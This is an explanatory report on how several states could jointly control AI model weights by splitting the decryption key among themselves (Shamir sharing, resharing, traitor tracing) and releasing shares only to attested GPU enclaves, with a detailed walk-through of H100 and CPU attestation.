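# Threshold key release to attested GPU enclaves for joint control of AI model weights

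## What the design is meant to do and the parts it uses

Threshold key release to attested GPU enclaves is a proposed way for several states to own one AI model without any state being able to take it for itself. The states keep the model encrypted, divide the decryption key among themselves, and send their pieces only to servers that can prove they run hardware and software the states approved beforehand. Each of these techniques is in use somewhere, but the full combination for a jointly owned model exists only as a design.

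The method protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights file can run the model, retrain it for another purpose or remove the restraints its makers trained into it, without anyone's permission. If a state gives the file back, nobody can check that it kept no copy. Companies that ship models to customers already have this problem. Once the weights leave the developer's own data centre, the developer has no technical way to enforce the contract, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

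States would get into this position by pooling resources. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. They project that a leading computing cluster will cost over $20 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and conclude that mid-sized economies can reach the frontier only together. The alternative is to buy access, which the seller can withdraw. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, base their argument for a multinational partnership on a case from June 2026. Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations, giving them access to a model with frontier cybersecurity capability, and Europe then lost that access.

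In a joint project, the members depend on each other in this way. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities, fewer than there are participating states, so most of the owners would have their model run in another country. They leave it to the founders to decide how to hold the finished model. They warn against relying on computers that non-members own, since the provider could tamper with the model or cut the service, but add in a note that this could change if better hardware security made it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access. The design described here depends on hardware security becoming that strong, and applies it among the members themselves.

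### The parts

The most familiar part is encryption at rest. If someone leaves a laptop with an encrypted disk on a train, the finder can't read the documents on it. In the same way, a joint project can encrypt the weights under one short secret, the weight key. It then matters little who holds the encrypted file, so every member could keep a copy. This protects the weights only while nobody is using the model. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that business data has been encrypted in storage and network traffic for years but sits unencrypted in memory while a model processes it. The weights must also be unencrypted in memory for the GPU to compute with them.

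An enclave is a part of a computer that hardware seals off from the rest, which is meant to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. iPhones use one to store and process the owner's biometric data. This design uses the server version, a protected virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a physical one) together with its GPUs. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how an encryption engine scrambles data before it goes out to memory and unscrambles it only for computation, which should protect the data even if an attacker controls the operating system.

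A distant government cannot see whether a server really has such an enclave, so it relies on attestation, a signed statement from the hardware of what it is and what software it has loaded. The party that checks the statement, called the verifier, relies on the chip maker, which built a secret signing key into the chip, much as a border officer relies on the state that issued a passport. That key and its circuitry are the root of trust. The verifier compares the fingerprints of firmware and software in the statement with a list of expected ones, the reference values. For a joint project, that list would describe the approved configuration, meaning the hardware, firmware, software and settings that the members have agreed may receive the key to the model weights.

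A threshold on a key works like a firm's instruction to its bank to honour a cheque only if at least two of its three directors have signed, a rule written as 2-of-3. Each member state holds a share of the key. A single share is useless, but any sufficient number of shares recovers the key. A group large enough to keep the others from reaching that number is called a blocking coalition. The cheque rule depends on a bank clerk following it, whereas the key threshold is enforced mathematically, so no official can waive it.

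The project encrypts the finished weights, stores the file and destroys the readable copies. When members want to run the model, they vote. The servers start an enclave and send its attestation to every member, and each member's own verifier checks it against the approved configuration. In the key release, members who consent send their shares of the weight key, encrypted so that only this enclave can open them. The enclave reassembles the key, decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and answers requests. It runs on a lease, a limited period after which it must erase the key and weights unless enough members renew their consent. After erasure, the host's machines hold nothing of use except the encrypted file.

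### Forethought's proposal and the gap in it

The clearest published proposal for threshold control of a jointly owned model is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a January 2026 note from the research organisation Forethought. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. It models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite network.

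The nine founding members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Half the computing capacity is in the United States and half is in other founding states. The United States holds 52% of the votes, so it can decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including whether to deploy a model or release its weights, require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The weights are also encrypted, "if technically feasible", with each founder holding parts, so that decrypting them requires two thirds of the founders to act together. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using "Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar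 method", a standard technique for splitting a secret.

Forethought says the encryption is there to guard against defection by the United States, which might, for example, take full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI. Kill switches in the data centres, which the leaders of every founding state could use, have the same purpose. The author doubts that Washington would accept the switches, and offers a milder variant in which each founding state owns a fraction of the GPUs and can destroy its own.

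The lock follows only half of the voting rule, because it counts founders but not their votes. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, so the United States can veto them with its 52%. Under the lock, however, six of the other eight founders could decrypt the weights against American wishes, and any four founders could block decryption. The split key therefore gives the smaller states some control over the weights that does not depend on the United States honouring a treaty, but it does not reproduce the treaty's balance of power. A real negotiation would probably get stuck on this point.

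The author calls the note a work in progress, expects many of its specifics to be wrong, and has since become more hesitant about whether an international AGI project is desirable at all. That hesitation is about the project, and any group of states that owns a model could still use the lock.

Splitting the key protects the weights only until the key is used. Suppose six founders agree to combine their parts, as they must if anyone is to use the model. The weights are then loaded into the memory of servers in, say, an American data centre, and they stay readable there, in a building that one member controls. One technician acting under orders can copy them and end joint control. A kill switch does not help much, because it stops machines and has no effect on a copy that has left them. Worse, the defection that Forethought fears would come while the model is in use, which is when the weights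 are unencrypted. Forethought does ask for very strong information security, but the stated purpose is to keep non-member states from stealing the weights.

Attested enclaves are meant to close this gap. The members would release their shares only to an enclave that has passed attestation, never to people in the host state, and the weights would be readable only inside that enclave. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an earlier proof of concept, made with the start-up Mithril Security, in which a custodian leases a model to a borrower who runs it on the borrower's own machines. According to the institute, a borrower in an ordinary deployment can trivially extract the weights without the custodian noticing, whereas an enclave gives the custodian hardware protection for the weights, trustworthy usage figures and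 an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The demonstration ran on Intel CPUs, which were too slow for serious use, and the institute conceded that some hardware attacks still needed mitigation. It imagined the United States leasing models to allies in this way, whereas in a joint project the borrower is one of the owners and the custodian is a committee of states.

### What already exists

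Attested key release for a single owner is a commercial product. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes how its cloud service Azure releases a key from its vault only to an enclave whose attestation matches a policy the owner attached when creating the key. This would not suit mutually suspicious states, because the vault accepts attestation results only from Microsoft's own attestation service, so one company runs the machines, keeps the key and checks the attestation.

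Vendors have recently turned to protecting model weights. In September 2026, OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets a model's developer set the conditions for decrypting its weights on other people's hardware. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers, though the release is a developer preview and the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real hardware. Fortanix (2026) sells a system that verifies each workload before releasing any key, and advertises it to AI laboratories whose models run on customers' premises. Google lets customers run its Gemini models in their own data centres on GPUs with confidential computing, the industry's term for enclave technology. Dell, which supplies servers for this, claims that models and data stay encrypted from system memory to GPU memory.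 These are the vendors' own accounts, and in each of them a single company decides who gets the key.

Systems for shared decisions are less developed. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, sketched one in *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate*, a submission to a US government consultation. Its enclave would permit a use of a model only if two of three bodies approved: the company, a national regulator and an ethics committee. OpenMined said that most of the pieces existed, but the end-to-end system did not yet.

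The closest published system, *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), comes from the blockchain field. Operators run a language model for clients and publish an encrypted record of each request and answer. If someone disputes an answer, a committee of verifiers starts attested enclaves. The holders of key shares release their shares only to those enclaves, which decrypt the record and run the request again. Like the design for states, this combines a t-of-n threshold with attestation. But the key decrypts logs rather than weights, and the parties deposit money that they lose if they cheat, which a government that seizes a data centre has not done.

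Governments have so far agreed on less than joint control of a model. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports on a November 2026 declaration in which the United States and nine partners call safeguarding AI technology and supply chains a shared endeavour, with no mention of a jointly owned model. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry expands sovereign artificial intelligence network to Vietnam and India* (2026), Project Tapestry, an international consortium for training models, has coordinated training across four sites while each kept its data on site. The project takes an open approach, and the announcement describes no joint control over access to the weights. No joint project is known to run the full design.

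### Who might cheat

In an example based on Forethought's proposal, nine member states each hold one share of the key, any six shares are enough to release it, and all the servers are in one of the nine, the host state. Forethought would spread the servers over several countries, but each site poses the same problem to the members that do not host it, so the example uses a single site for simplicity. Any four members can block a release by withholding their shares. The host has only one share, but its advantage is that the building housing the servers is on its territory.

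- The host state controls the site, the electricity, the police and the courts. It can give the operator secret orders, and its engineers can work on the chips for as long as they like. It can also just cut the power, which no cryptography prevents; the other eight would then need the encrypted file and suitable servers somewhere else.
- Other members can cheat as well. Six of them acting together can release the key to a configuration that the remaining three never accepted, and four can freeze the project to extract concessions. One member that leaks its share, or loses it to a spy, does no harm by itself, but it brings everyone else one step nearer to the threshold.
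- The chip maker built the root of trust. If it vouched for a false chip, or if somebody got hold of its signing keys, an ordinary server could pass for an enclave and collect the shares. Alves and colleagues do not list the chip maker among their adversaries; they assume that the hardware is sound. States might not want to. Abecassis and colleagues remark that access to computing power in practice means American GPUs, so with servers in the United States the host and the chip maker would answer to the same government.
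- The operator is the company that runs the data centre, and perhaps also the one that trained the model, since Forethought would contract development out to a firm such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The enclave is supposed to shut out its staff while the model runs. It cannot undo a copy that someone made earlier: unless training also took place inside enclaves, the contractor had the weights in readable form before the members encrypted anything.
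- The outside thief, most seriously the intelligence service of a non-member, gains nothing from the encrypted file. It would have to rob six members of their shares, or find a flaw in the enclave. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take a level of security never seen before, and that concerned one country guarding its own secrets, without nine governments each looking after a share.

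These parties may act together. The host state and the operator will usually be one adversary, because a company has to obey the courts of the country where its machines are. A host state working with the chip maker is harder to defend against, because the other members would be relying on the chip maker's signature as proof of what the host has done with the servers.

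## Splitting the decryption key among member states

The members of a joint project can encrypt the whole weights file once with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same short key to encrypt and decrypt, and then they only need to split the key. AES, the usual choice, has a 32-byte key in its strongest version, while the weights file of a large model can run to hundreds of gigabytes or more. Splitting the file itself would be wasteful because, in the standard technique, each piece is as long as the thing being split. Nine members would each have to store a piece the size of the model, and they would have to process every piece again whenever the membership changed.

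The project can also lock the weight key with a second key, called the wrapping key, and the members then split the wrapping key instead of the weight key. This is most useful with public-key cryptography, where a public key locks and a separate private key unlocks. If the members split only the private key, anyone can lock a new model for them, but they can unlock it only together.

### Shamir's scheme by hand

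*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that the cabinet opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Forethought's proposal has nine founders and needs six of them to unlock, which would take 126 padlocks and 56 keys per founder. That is still impractical.

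Shamir replaced the locks with polynomial curves. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general t points determine exactly one polynomial curve of degree t − 1. The secret is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and the shares are other points on the curve.

For example, in a 2-of-3 split of the secret 7, the dealer, who makes the shares, picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. All arithmetic is modulo 17, so each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 17.

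| Member | Point on the line | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 5 |

Suppose members 1 and 2 combine their shares. The line goes from 12 at x = 1 to 0 at x = 2, so its slope is −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. Its value at x = 0 is therefore 12 − 5 = 7. A shorter way is to double member 1's share and subtract member 2's, which gives 24 − 0 = 24, or 7 modulo 17.

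Member 1 alone knows only the 12. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 12, 1 with a slope of 11, or 16 with a slope of 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 secrets are still equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help. A real split uses a prime number of about 78 digits in place of 17. In a 6-of-9 split the curve has five random coefficients, and five members together still learn nothing about the secret.

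### Making a key that nobody holds

The dealer in this example knows the secret, 7. That's fine for a company guarding its own keys, but for nine states, a dealer would be a tenth party with more power than any of them. The states could have the dealer work in front of witnesses and destroy its machine afterwards, but nobody could prove that no copy of the key survived.

Distributed key generation removes the need for a single dealer. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), published by the US standards institute, defines it as a protocol in which several parties generate shares of a fresh key "such that the key is never assembled in one place". In the simplest version, every member acts as dealer for its own secret. Suppose, working modulo 17, that member 1 picks the line 3 + 2x, member 2 picks 9 + 4x and member 3 picks 12 + 16x. Each member sends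 the other two their points on its line, then adds its own point to the two it receives. Member 1 has 5 from its own line, 13 from member 2 and 11 from member 3, which add up to 29, or 12 modulo 17. The same steps give member 2 the share 0 and member 3 the share 5.

Those are the shares from the table. The three lines add up to 7 + 5x, but nobody ever wrote down the 7. To find it, member 1 would need the 9 and the 12, which the other members never disclosed.

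Even if the members split the weight key directly, one machine has the whole key for a while, because it needs the key to encrypt the weights. The machine either generates the key and acts as dealer, or receives it from the members after they generate it jointly.

Public-key wrapping works better here because the machine that encrypts the weights never holds the private key, which can also unlock every later model. The members jointly generate the wrapping key pair and publish the public key. The machine generates a weight key, encrypts the weights with it, wraps the weight key under the public key, and erases the weight key and the unencrypted weights. Holding the weight key gives the machine no extra access, since it already had the unencrypted weights.

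### Using the key without rebuilding it

The obvious way to use a split key is to combine enough shares to rebuild it. In EigenAI, which Alves and colleagues describe, each enclave rebuilds the private key for the encrypted records. If any one enclave then leaked the key, the split would no longer protect any record that key can decrypt.

In threshold decryption the members never combine their shares. Each member computes something with its own share and hands over only the result. Many older public-key schemes hide the wrapped key behind a number of the form cˢ, where c travels openly with the ciphertext and s is the private key. Suppose s = 7 again, and the powers of c repeat every 17 steps. Member 1 sends c¹² and member 2 sends c⁰. The combiner squares member 1's number and divides by member 2's to get c²⁴, which equals c⁷. This applies the earlier rule, double one share and subtract the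 other, to exponents. The combiner can now unwrap the weight key without seeing either share or s. At the sizes used in practice, today's computers cannot feasibly recover 12 from c¹².

Threshold decryption doesn't add much protection for a joint project with a single model. The enclave ends up with the weight key and the weights under either method, so a leak from the enclave exposes that model. Threshold decryption does protect the other models, because the private key is still split after the leak and the members have to take part again in each unwrapping. They can get much of the same benefit with less effort by making and splitting a fresh weight key for each version of the model, though they then have more shares to keep safe.

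### False shares, stolen shares and departing members

If a dealer gives member 2 a wrong share, member 2 may not find out until the members first try to unlock the weights, years later, after the project has destroyed every readable copy. Verifiable secret sharing lets each member check its share on the day it arrives. The dealer publishes c⁷ and c⁵, which commit it to one line without revealing that line. Member 1 checks that c¹² equals c⁷ × c⁵, and member 2 makes the matching check for its own share.

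The published numbers also make it possible to identify a member that later hands in a false share. States need this more than most users do, because a false share is an easy way to sabotage a release while seeming to cooperate. Brandão and Peralta accept schemes in which a dishonest participant can make the procedure fail, as long as availability isn't critical, but for a jointly owned model it is. A member that could make a release fail anonymously would have a veto that no treaty gave it. The project would therefore want what they call identifiable abort, in which the procedure may fail but the others learn who made it fail.

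A spy could also collect six shares slowly, by stealing one a year from a different member. Shamir proposed changing the shares regularly without changing the secret, by drawing a new curve that crosses the axis at the same height. If the members add 4x to the old line, it becomes 7 + 9x, and the new shares are 16, 8 and 0. A thief with member 1's old share and member 2's new one computes 2 × 12 − 8 = 16 instead of the secret, 7. The members don't need a dealer for this either, since each can contribute a random line through zero. They must erase their old shares, though, and refresh faster than anyone can collect six.

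Adding a member is easy because it gets a new point on the curve and the others keep theirs. Departures are harder. Shamir noted that a departing executive's piece is gone only when he has made it inaccessible even to himself, and a state cannot prove it has done this. The remaining members have to assume that an expelled state keeps its share and may use it or give it away. If they do nothing, someone outside the project permanently holds one of the six shares that open the weights.

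After a state is expelled, the remaining eight reshare. They use their existing shares to produce a new set on a new curve, perhaps with a new threshold, and destroy the old ones. Any six of the nine old shares would still recover the key, and the expelled state won't erase its own, so at least four of the remaining eight must actually erase theirs.

Resharing also requires at least six of the old shares. Any six members can therefore reshare among themselves and drop the other three, whether or not the expulsion is lawful. This gives them no new power, since those six could already decrypt the weights.

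Resharing the key does nothing about copies of the encrypted file. The design lets every member keep a copy, so an expelled state leaves with one. The others can encrypt the weights again under a new weight key, but the expelled state's copy still opens with the old key, so the old shares have to stay erased for as long as anyone cares about the old model. The project could instead keep the file only in one or two vaults. Whoever ran the vaults could then withhold it, and a host state that shut them down would end the project for everyone. Giving every member a copy and strictly erasing old shares looks like the smaller risk.

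### Six of nine

In a t-of-n split, any t members can open, any n − t + 1 can block, and the project survives the loss of n − t shares. For nine members:

| Rule | Members needed to open | Members able to block | Shares the project can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

A higher threshold makes theft and conspiracy harder but makes obstruction and accidental loss more dangerous. Shamir suggested a bare majority, here 5-of-9, which tolerates four destroyed shares or four exposed ones. The 6-of-9 rule tolerates five exposed shares but only three destroyed.

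Lost shares and governments that refuse to cooperate both reduce the number of spare shares. Suppose decryption requires six of nine shares, a fire destroys one, and two governments refuse to provide theirs. The six remaining governments can still decrypt the weights, but each now has a veto. If one of their shares is also lost, the other five can't decrypt the weights until one of the two governments that refused agrees to cooperate.

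A government that wants to obstruct may also claim that it has lost its share, and no test can disprove this. If at least six of the others still have working shares, they can jointly compute the missing share and reissue it, and a government that refuses the replacement has to obstruct openly. Backups would reduce accidental losses, but each one adds a copy that could be stolen.

### Matching the shares to the votes

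Forethought's draft gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to veto any major decision. But under a plain 6-of-9 split of the decryption key, six other founders could decrypt the weights over its objections.

The fix is to give the United States a random number a and split s − a, where s is the key, among the other eight founders with a 5-of-8 Shamir scheme. In the small example, the United States would hold 11 and the eight would share 13, and 11 + 13 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. Someone who has only one of these numbers learns nothing about the key. Opening the weights now takes the United States plus any five of the eight, so six founders in all. The United States alone can block, as can any four of the others. The key can still be recovered if up to three of the eight shares are lost, but not if the American part is lost.

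Shamir's paper offers a fix for that last weakness. It describes a company whose president holds three points on the curve while ordinary executives hold one each. The United States could hold four points and the eight other founders one each, with nine of the twelve required to open the weights. The United States and five others have nine points. The United States and four others have only eight, as do the eight others without it, so exactly the same groups can open the weights as before. But if the United States loses one of its four points, it can still open them with six other founders. Using a single curve also makes the points simpler to refresh.

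Forethought wants the encryption mainly to guard against American defection, and it still does so with an American veto, because the United States can't decrypt the weights without five partners. The veto does leave the smaller founders worse off if the United States withdraws. Under the plain split, six of them could take their copies of the encrypted weights elsewhere and carry on, but under the repaired split the United States can block decryption permanently. The repaired split matches the draft treaty, which already gives the United States a veto over major decisions. If the smaller founders want an escape route, they would do better to negotiate it openly than to get it by choosing the plain form of Shamir's scheme.

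The treaty lets the United States take ordinary decisions alone, but any four of the eight states can refuse their shares for any purpose. If day-to-day running depends on fresh shares, four small states can block those decisions. The founders would have to agree on which releases count as major.

The key split could copy the voting rule exactly, but this would be awkward. The draft gives the other founders 15% of the equity, reserves 10% for countries in good standing and offers 23% for sale to non-founding members. The shares add up to 100% only if the eight other founders hold the 15% jointly. The United States and all eight would then have 67%, barely two thirds. With only five of the eight, the United States would have about 61%, assuming the eight have equal holdings, so the repaired lock would open for a group that might still lose the vote.

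To reproduce the rule, the members could divide the key into two parts, both needed to decrypt, and split one part 67-of-100 by equity and the other 6-of-9 by founder. Shamir's method could easily handle that many shares. But non-founding members would also hold key shares, which gives spies more targets, and the key would have to be reshared after each sale of equity. The draft treaty also lets companies buy equity without votes, so the founders would first have to decide whether the two-thirds threshold counts that equity. The rule "the United States and five others" is simple enough for a minister to check, and the treaty can deal with the rest.

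### Members who collude

In the 2-of-3 example, members 1 and 2 recover the number 7, and so do members 1 and 3. Every quorum rebuilds the same key, so a leaked key doesn't show who leaked it. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) explains that if members are open to bribes, a quorum can sell a decryption key that reveals nothing about the sellers, and so profit without risk.

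Under a plain 6-of-9 split, six founding states could meet in an embassy, rebuild the key and decrypt their own copy of the weights on ordinary servers. Attestation wouldn't stop them because they would never start an enclave. Members normally keep the key off unapproved machines by refusing to send their shares there, but these six would have agreed to combine theirs. The other three would have no way of finding out.

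Cryptographers have been working on traceable secret sharing since 2021. According to Hoffmann's *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem*, shares in the original scheme grew with the square of the secret's length, and Boneh, Partap and Rotem produced the first practical constructions in 2024. In their model, corrupt members put their shares into a "reconstruction box", a program that outputs the secret once the buyer enters enough further shares. In a 6-of-9 split, a box containing two leaked shares would need four more. An investigator who obtains the box can test it with chosen inputs and work out whose shares it contains.

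*Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) extends traceable sharing from simple thresholds to general rules about who may reconstruct the key, including the split with a required American part. The earlier schemes also assumed that every share was valid. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) address this by combining traceable with verifiable sharing.

The method has limits. Farràs and Guiot (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes*, prove an impossibility result for boxes that remember earlier queries. This kind of tracing also concerns only coalitions below the threshold, because a coalition that reaches it can rebuild the secret and leak that instead, as *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) points out. So tracing might catch an official who sells one state's share, but not six governments acting together.

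Threshold traitor tracing applies when enough key holders collude to reach the decryption threshold. The colluders build a decoder that decrypts any ciphertext it is given, and by querying the decoder, a tracer can identify at least one of them. Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026) show in *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* that existing techniques fail when the buyer of the decoder is a committee member, as would normally be the case in a joint project. They address this by identifying several traitors instead of one.

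*Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Boneh, Partap and Zhandry, 2026) finds that, with all existing techniques, a scheme that catches nearly all of t traitors needs ciphertexts whose size grows at least in proportion to t. The paper's own construction for catching all t needs ciphertexts whose size grows with t². This growth is a problem in a system with thousands of participants, but here t is six and the ciphertext holds one short key, so a joint project could ignore it.

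The more serious obstacle is that the tracer needs to obtain the decoder. Criminals who sell decoders have to hand them to customers, so one may eventually reach the police, but a group of governments would use the key once, in its own data centre, and show it to nobody. *Detecting Rogue Decryption in (Threshold) Encryption via Self-Incriminating Proofs* (Chiang, David and colleagues, 2024) proposes schemes in which anyone who decrypts also produces evidence of having done so. A joint project needs something like this, but so far it exists only as research.

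Until then, the members' best protection is to choose a threshold that no likely bloc can reach. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the United States and the four founders with which it already shares intelligence could decrypt the weights on their own. They would be one part short under a 6-of-9 rule or under the split with a required American part.

### Quantum computers and the state of the standards

Quantum computers don't threaten Shamir's scheme itself, because fewer shares than the threshold contain no information about the secret. The cipher on the weights also remains suitable. According to Regenscheid's March presentation of NIST's plans (2026), symmetric ciphers with at least 128 bits of classical security will stay approved.

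The weak point is the public-key wrapping. A large enough quantum computer could work out s from cˢ without any shares. A thief or an expelled member can copy the encrypted weights and the wrapped key today and wait for such a machine. Rewrapping the key later doesn't protect copies already taken, so the members have to choose a quantum-resistant method before they first encrypt the weights, even if such machines are far off. NIST's draft timetable deprecates the vulnerable public-key methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. Brandão and Peralta note that hybrids, which protect the same secret with both an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both, may remain in use.

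Quantum-resistant threshold decryption is still at an early stage. NIST has standardised ML-KEM for quantum-resistant key establishment, and Brandão and Peralta invite schemes that split its core decryption step. But they think splitting one side of a complete standardised key exchange is likely impractical, because the members would also have to carry out the key-derivation steps jointly on split data.

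NIST's call asks teams to submit threshold schemes for public analysis and is not itself a standard. NIST expects to write a first report around 2027. The original timetable asked for complete submissions by 19 October 2026, but NIST has since said on its project page that it will confirm the deadlines only after a third round of preview talks, scheduled into mid-October. The three rounds list 60 proposals. About 40 concern digital signatures, and only seven list public-key encryption, the category a joint project needs. At least four of those seven aim at quantum-resistant threshold encryption. Amber and Adamas rely on lattice problems, as ML-KEM does. Kea relies on isogenies, a kind of map between elliptic curves. THQC is for HQC, another method that NIST is standardising. The call requires teams to discuss how their schemes would recover from leaked shares, but not to build the recovery.

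A project that had to encrypt its weights now would therefore do better to split each weight key directly with Shamir's scheme and leave threshold decryption for later. The security of the stored weights would then not depend on public-key cryptography, though the shares would still need quantum-resistant protection on their way to the enclave. The members would, however, have to accept a dealer to split the key. The natural candidate is an attested enclave that encrypts the weights, splits the key and then erases both the key and the unencrypted weights, since the machine that does the encrypting needs access to both anyway.

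## How a GPU server proves what it is running

Before a member state sends its share to a server in the host state, its verifier has to check two attestations, one from the server's CPU and one from its GPU. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 was the first commercial GPU to support enclaves, and most of the published detail concerns it. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs how it works from driver code, patents and experiments.

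### From the factory to a running server

The chain begins when NVIDIA makes the chip. According to its 2023 white paper on the H100, NVIDIA burns a private key, different for every chip, into fuses in the silicon, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private one. It also issues a certificate, a signed document that ties the public key to that chip. All the evidence for this step comes from NVIDIA, so the members have to trust that it certifies only genuine chips and that it destroyed the copies. Nobody outside the company can check the second claim.

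A GPU runs in its ordinary mode until the host switches on confidential mode and resets it. As the GPU restarts, its firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the chip, wipes the memory and sets up a firewall. The firewall stops the rest of the machine from reading the protected part of the GPU's memory or most of its control registers. Programmers can measure performance in a separate developer mode, but the security protections are off in that mode, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the H100's confidential mode. The host chooses the mode, but the members don't have to trust the host to report it correctly, because a GPU in developer mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

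The GPU loads its firmware in stages. Under secure boot, each stage runs the next only if NVIDIA has signed it. This blocks firmware written by the host but could allow an old NVIDIA version with a known flaw. Measured boot makes old versions detectable. The chip computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and keeps the hashes for its report. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU then mixes its fused secret with some of these measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key, which signs the report. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key. The GPU supplies this evidence, but the members still have to trust that NVIDIA built the circuitry correctly and that the firmware it signs is sound.

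The GPU can't protect the weights alone, because a program on the CPU has to decrypt them in the server's main memory and pass them to the GPU. That program runs in a protected virtual machine, which requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV feature (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory. It also hashes the image, the software package from which the virtual machine starts, and signs a report that contains the hash. Only this report can show whether the server started the software that the members approved, because the GPU's report covers little beyond the GPU's own firmware, settings and driver version. The members therefore have to trust AMD or Intel as well as NVIDIA.

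NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, then opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The two use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret that others can't learn by reading their messages. They derive separate keys from it for each kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys in all for an H100.

### From the random number to the verdict

A host could save a good report, tamper with the server and then send the old report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the GPU includes it in what it signs. NVIDIA specifies at least 128 random bits, which allows far too many possible values for a host to collect signed answers in advance. NVIDIA's attestation software can generate the nonce for a customer, but each member should generate its own so that it doesn't have to trust anyone else about how recent the report is.

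On the H100, the signed report holds 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component or setting. It also has a data block that identifies the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. To decide whether to trust the signature, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the two for its attestation key and its device key. The driver supplies the other three, ending in NVIDIA's self-signed root certificate.

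The driver runs on the host's machine, so the verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with its own stored copy. Otherwise a host could invent a chip and a certificate authority to vouch for it, then send a chain in which every signature is valid.

The verifier also checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Revocation matters more here than on the web, where certificates soon expire. In a sample result that Intel (2026) publishes for its own attestation service, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999. If somebody extracts the key from a chip, the key will keep working until NVIDIA learns of the theft and revokes the certificate.

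Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. NVIDIA supplies the GPU's values as signed files, one for the driver version and one for the VBIOS version, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. The project has to supply the reference value for the virtual machine image, since NVIDIA and the CPU makers don't know which image the members approved.

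An H100 in confidential mode accepts no work until the user or NVIDIA's software sets a "ready" flag after attestation. In developer mode, the flag is on from the start. The flag helps customers avoid mistakes on their own machines, but it doesn't protect a distant member state, which should withhold its key share until its own verifier has accepted the attestation.

### Why the two reports have to belong together

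Both reports can be genuine and still mislead the members if the two chips aren't working together. A host using only the GPU's report could run NVIDIA's driver in an ordinary virtual machine that its staff can read. The GPU would still sign a good report, because the report covers the GPU and not the machine at the other end of its session, and the weights would pass through memory the host can read. Intel therefore describes attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete.

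The reverse case is just as bad. A protected virtual machine on a genuine CPU could start the approved image but send the weights to a GPU in ordinary mode. Gu and colleagues note that host administrators can freely read a GPU's memory in that mode.

A more careful host would use two servers. Server A has a protected virtual machine and an ordinary GPU, and server B has a GPU in confidential mode. When the members' nonce arrives, the host passes it to the CPU in A and the GPU in B, and returns both reports. Both reports are fresh, correctly signed and consistent with the reference values, but the weights would go to the unprotected GPU in A. A shared nonce only shows that the two chips answered the same request. Sending the two reports in one package, as Intel's client software does, doesn't by itself show that the chips are in the same server.

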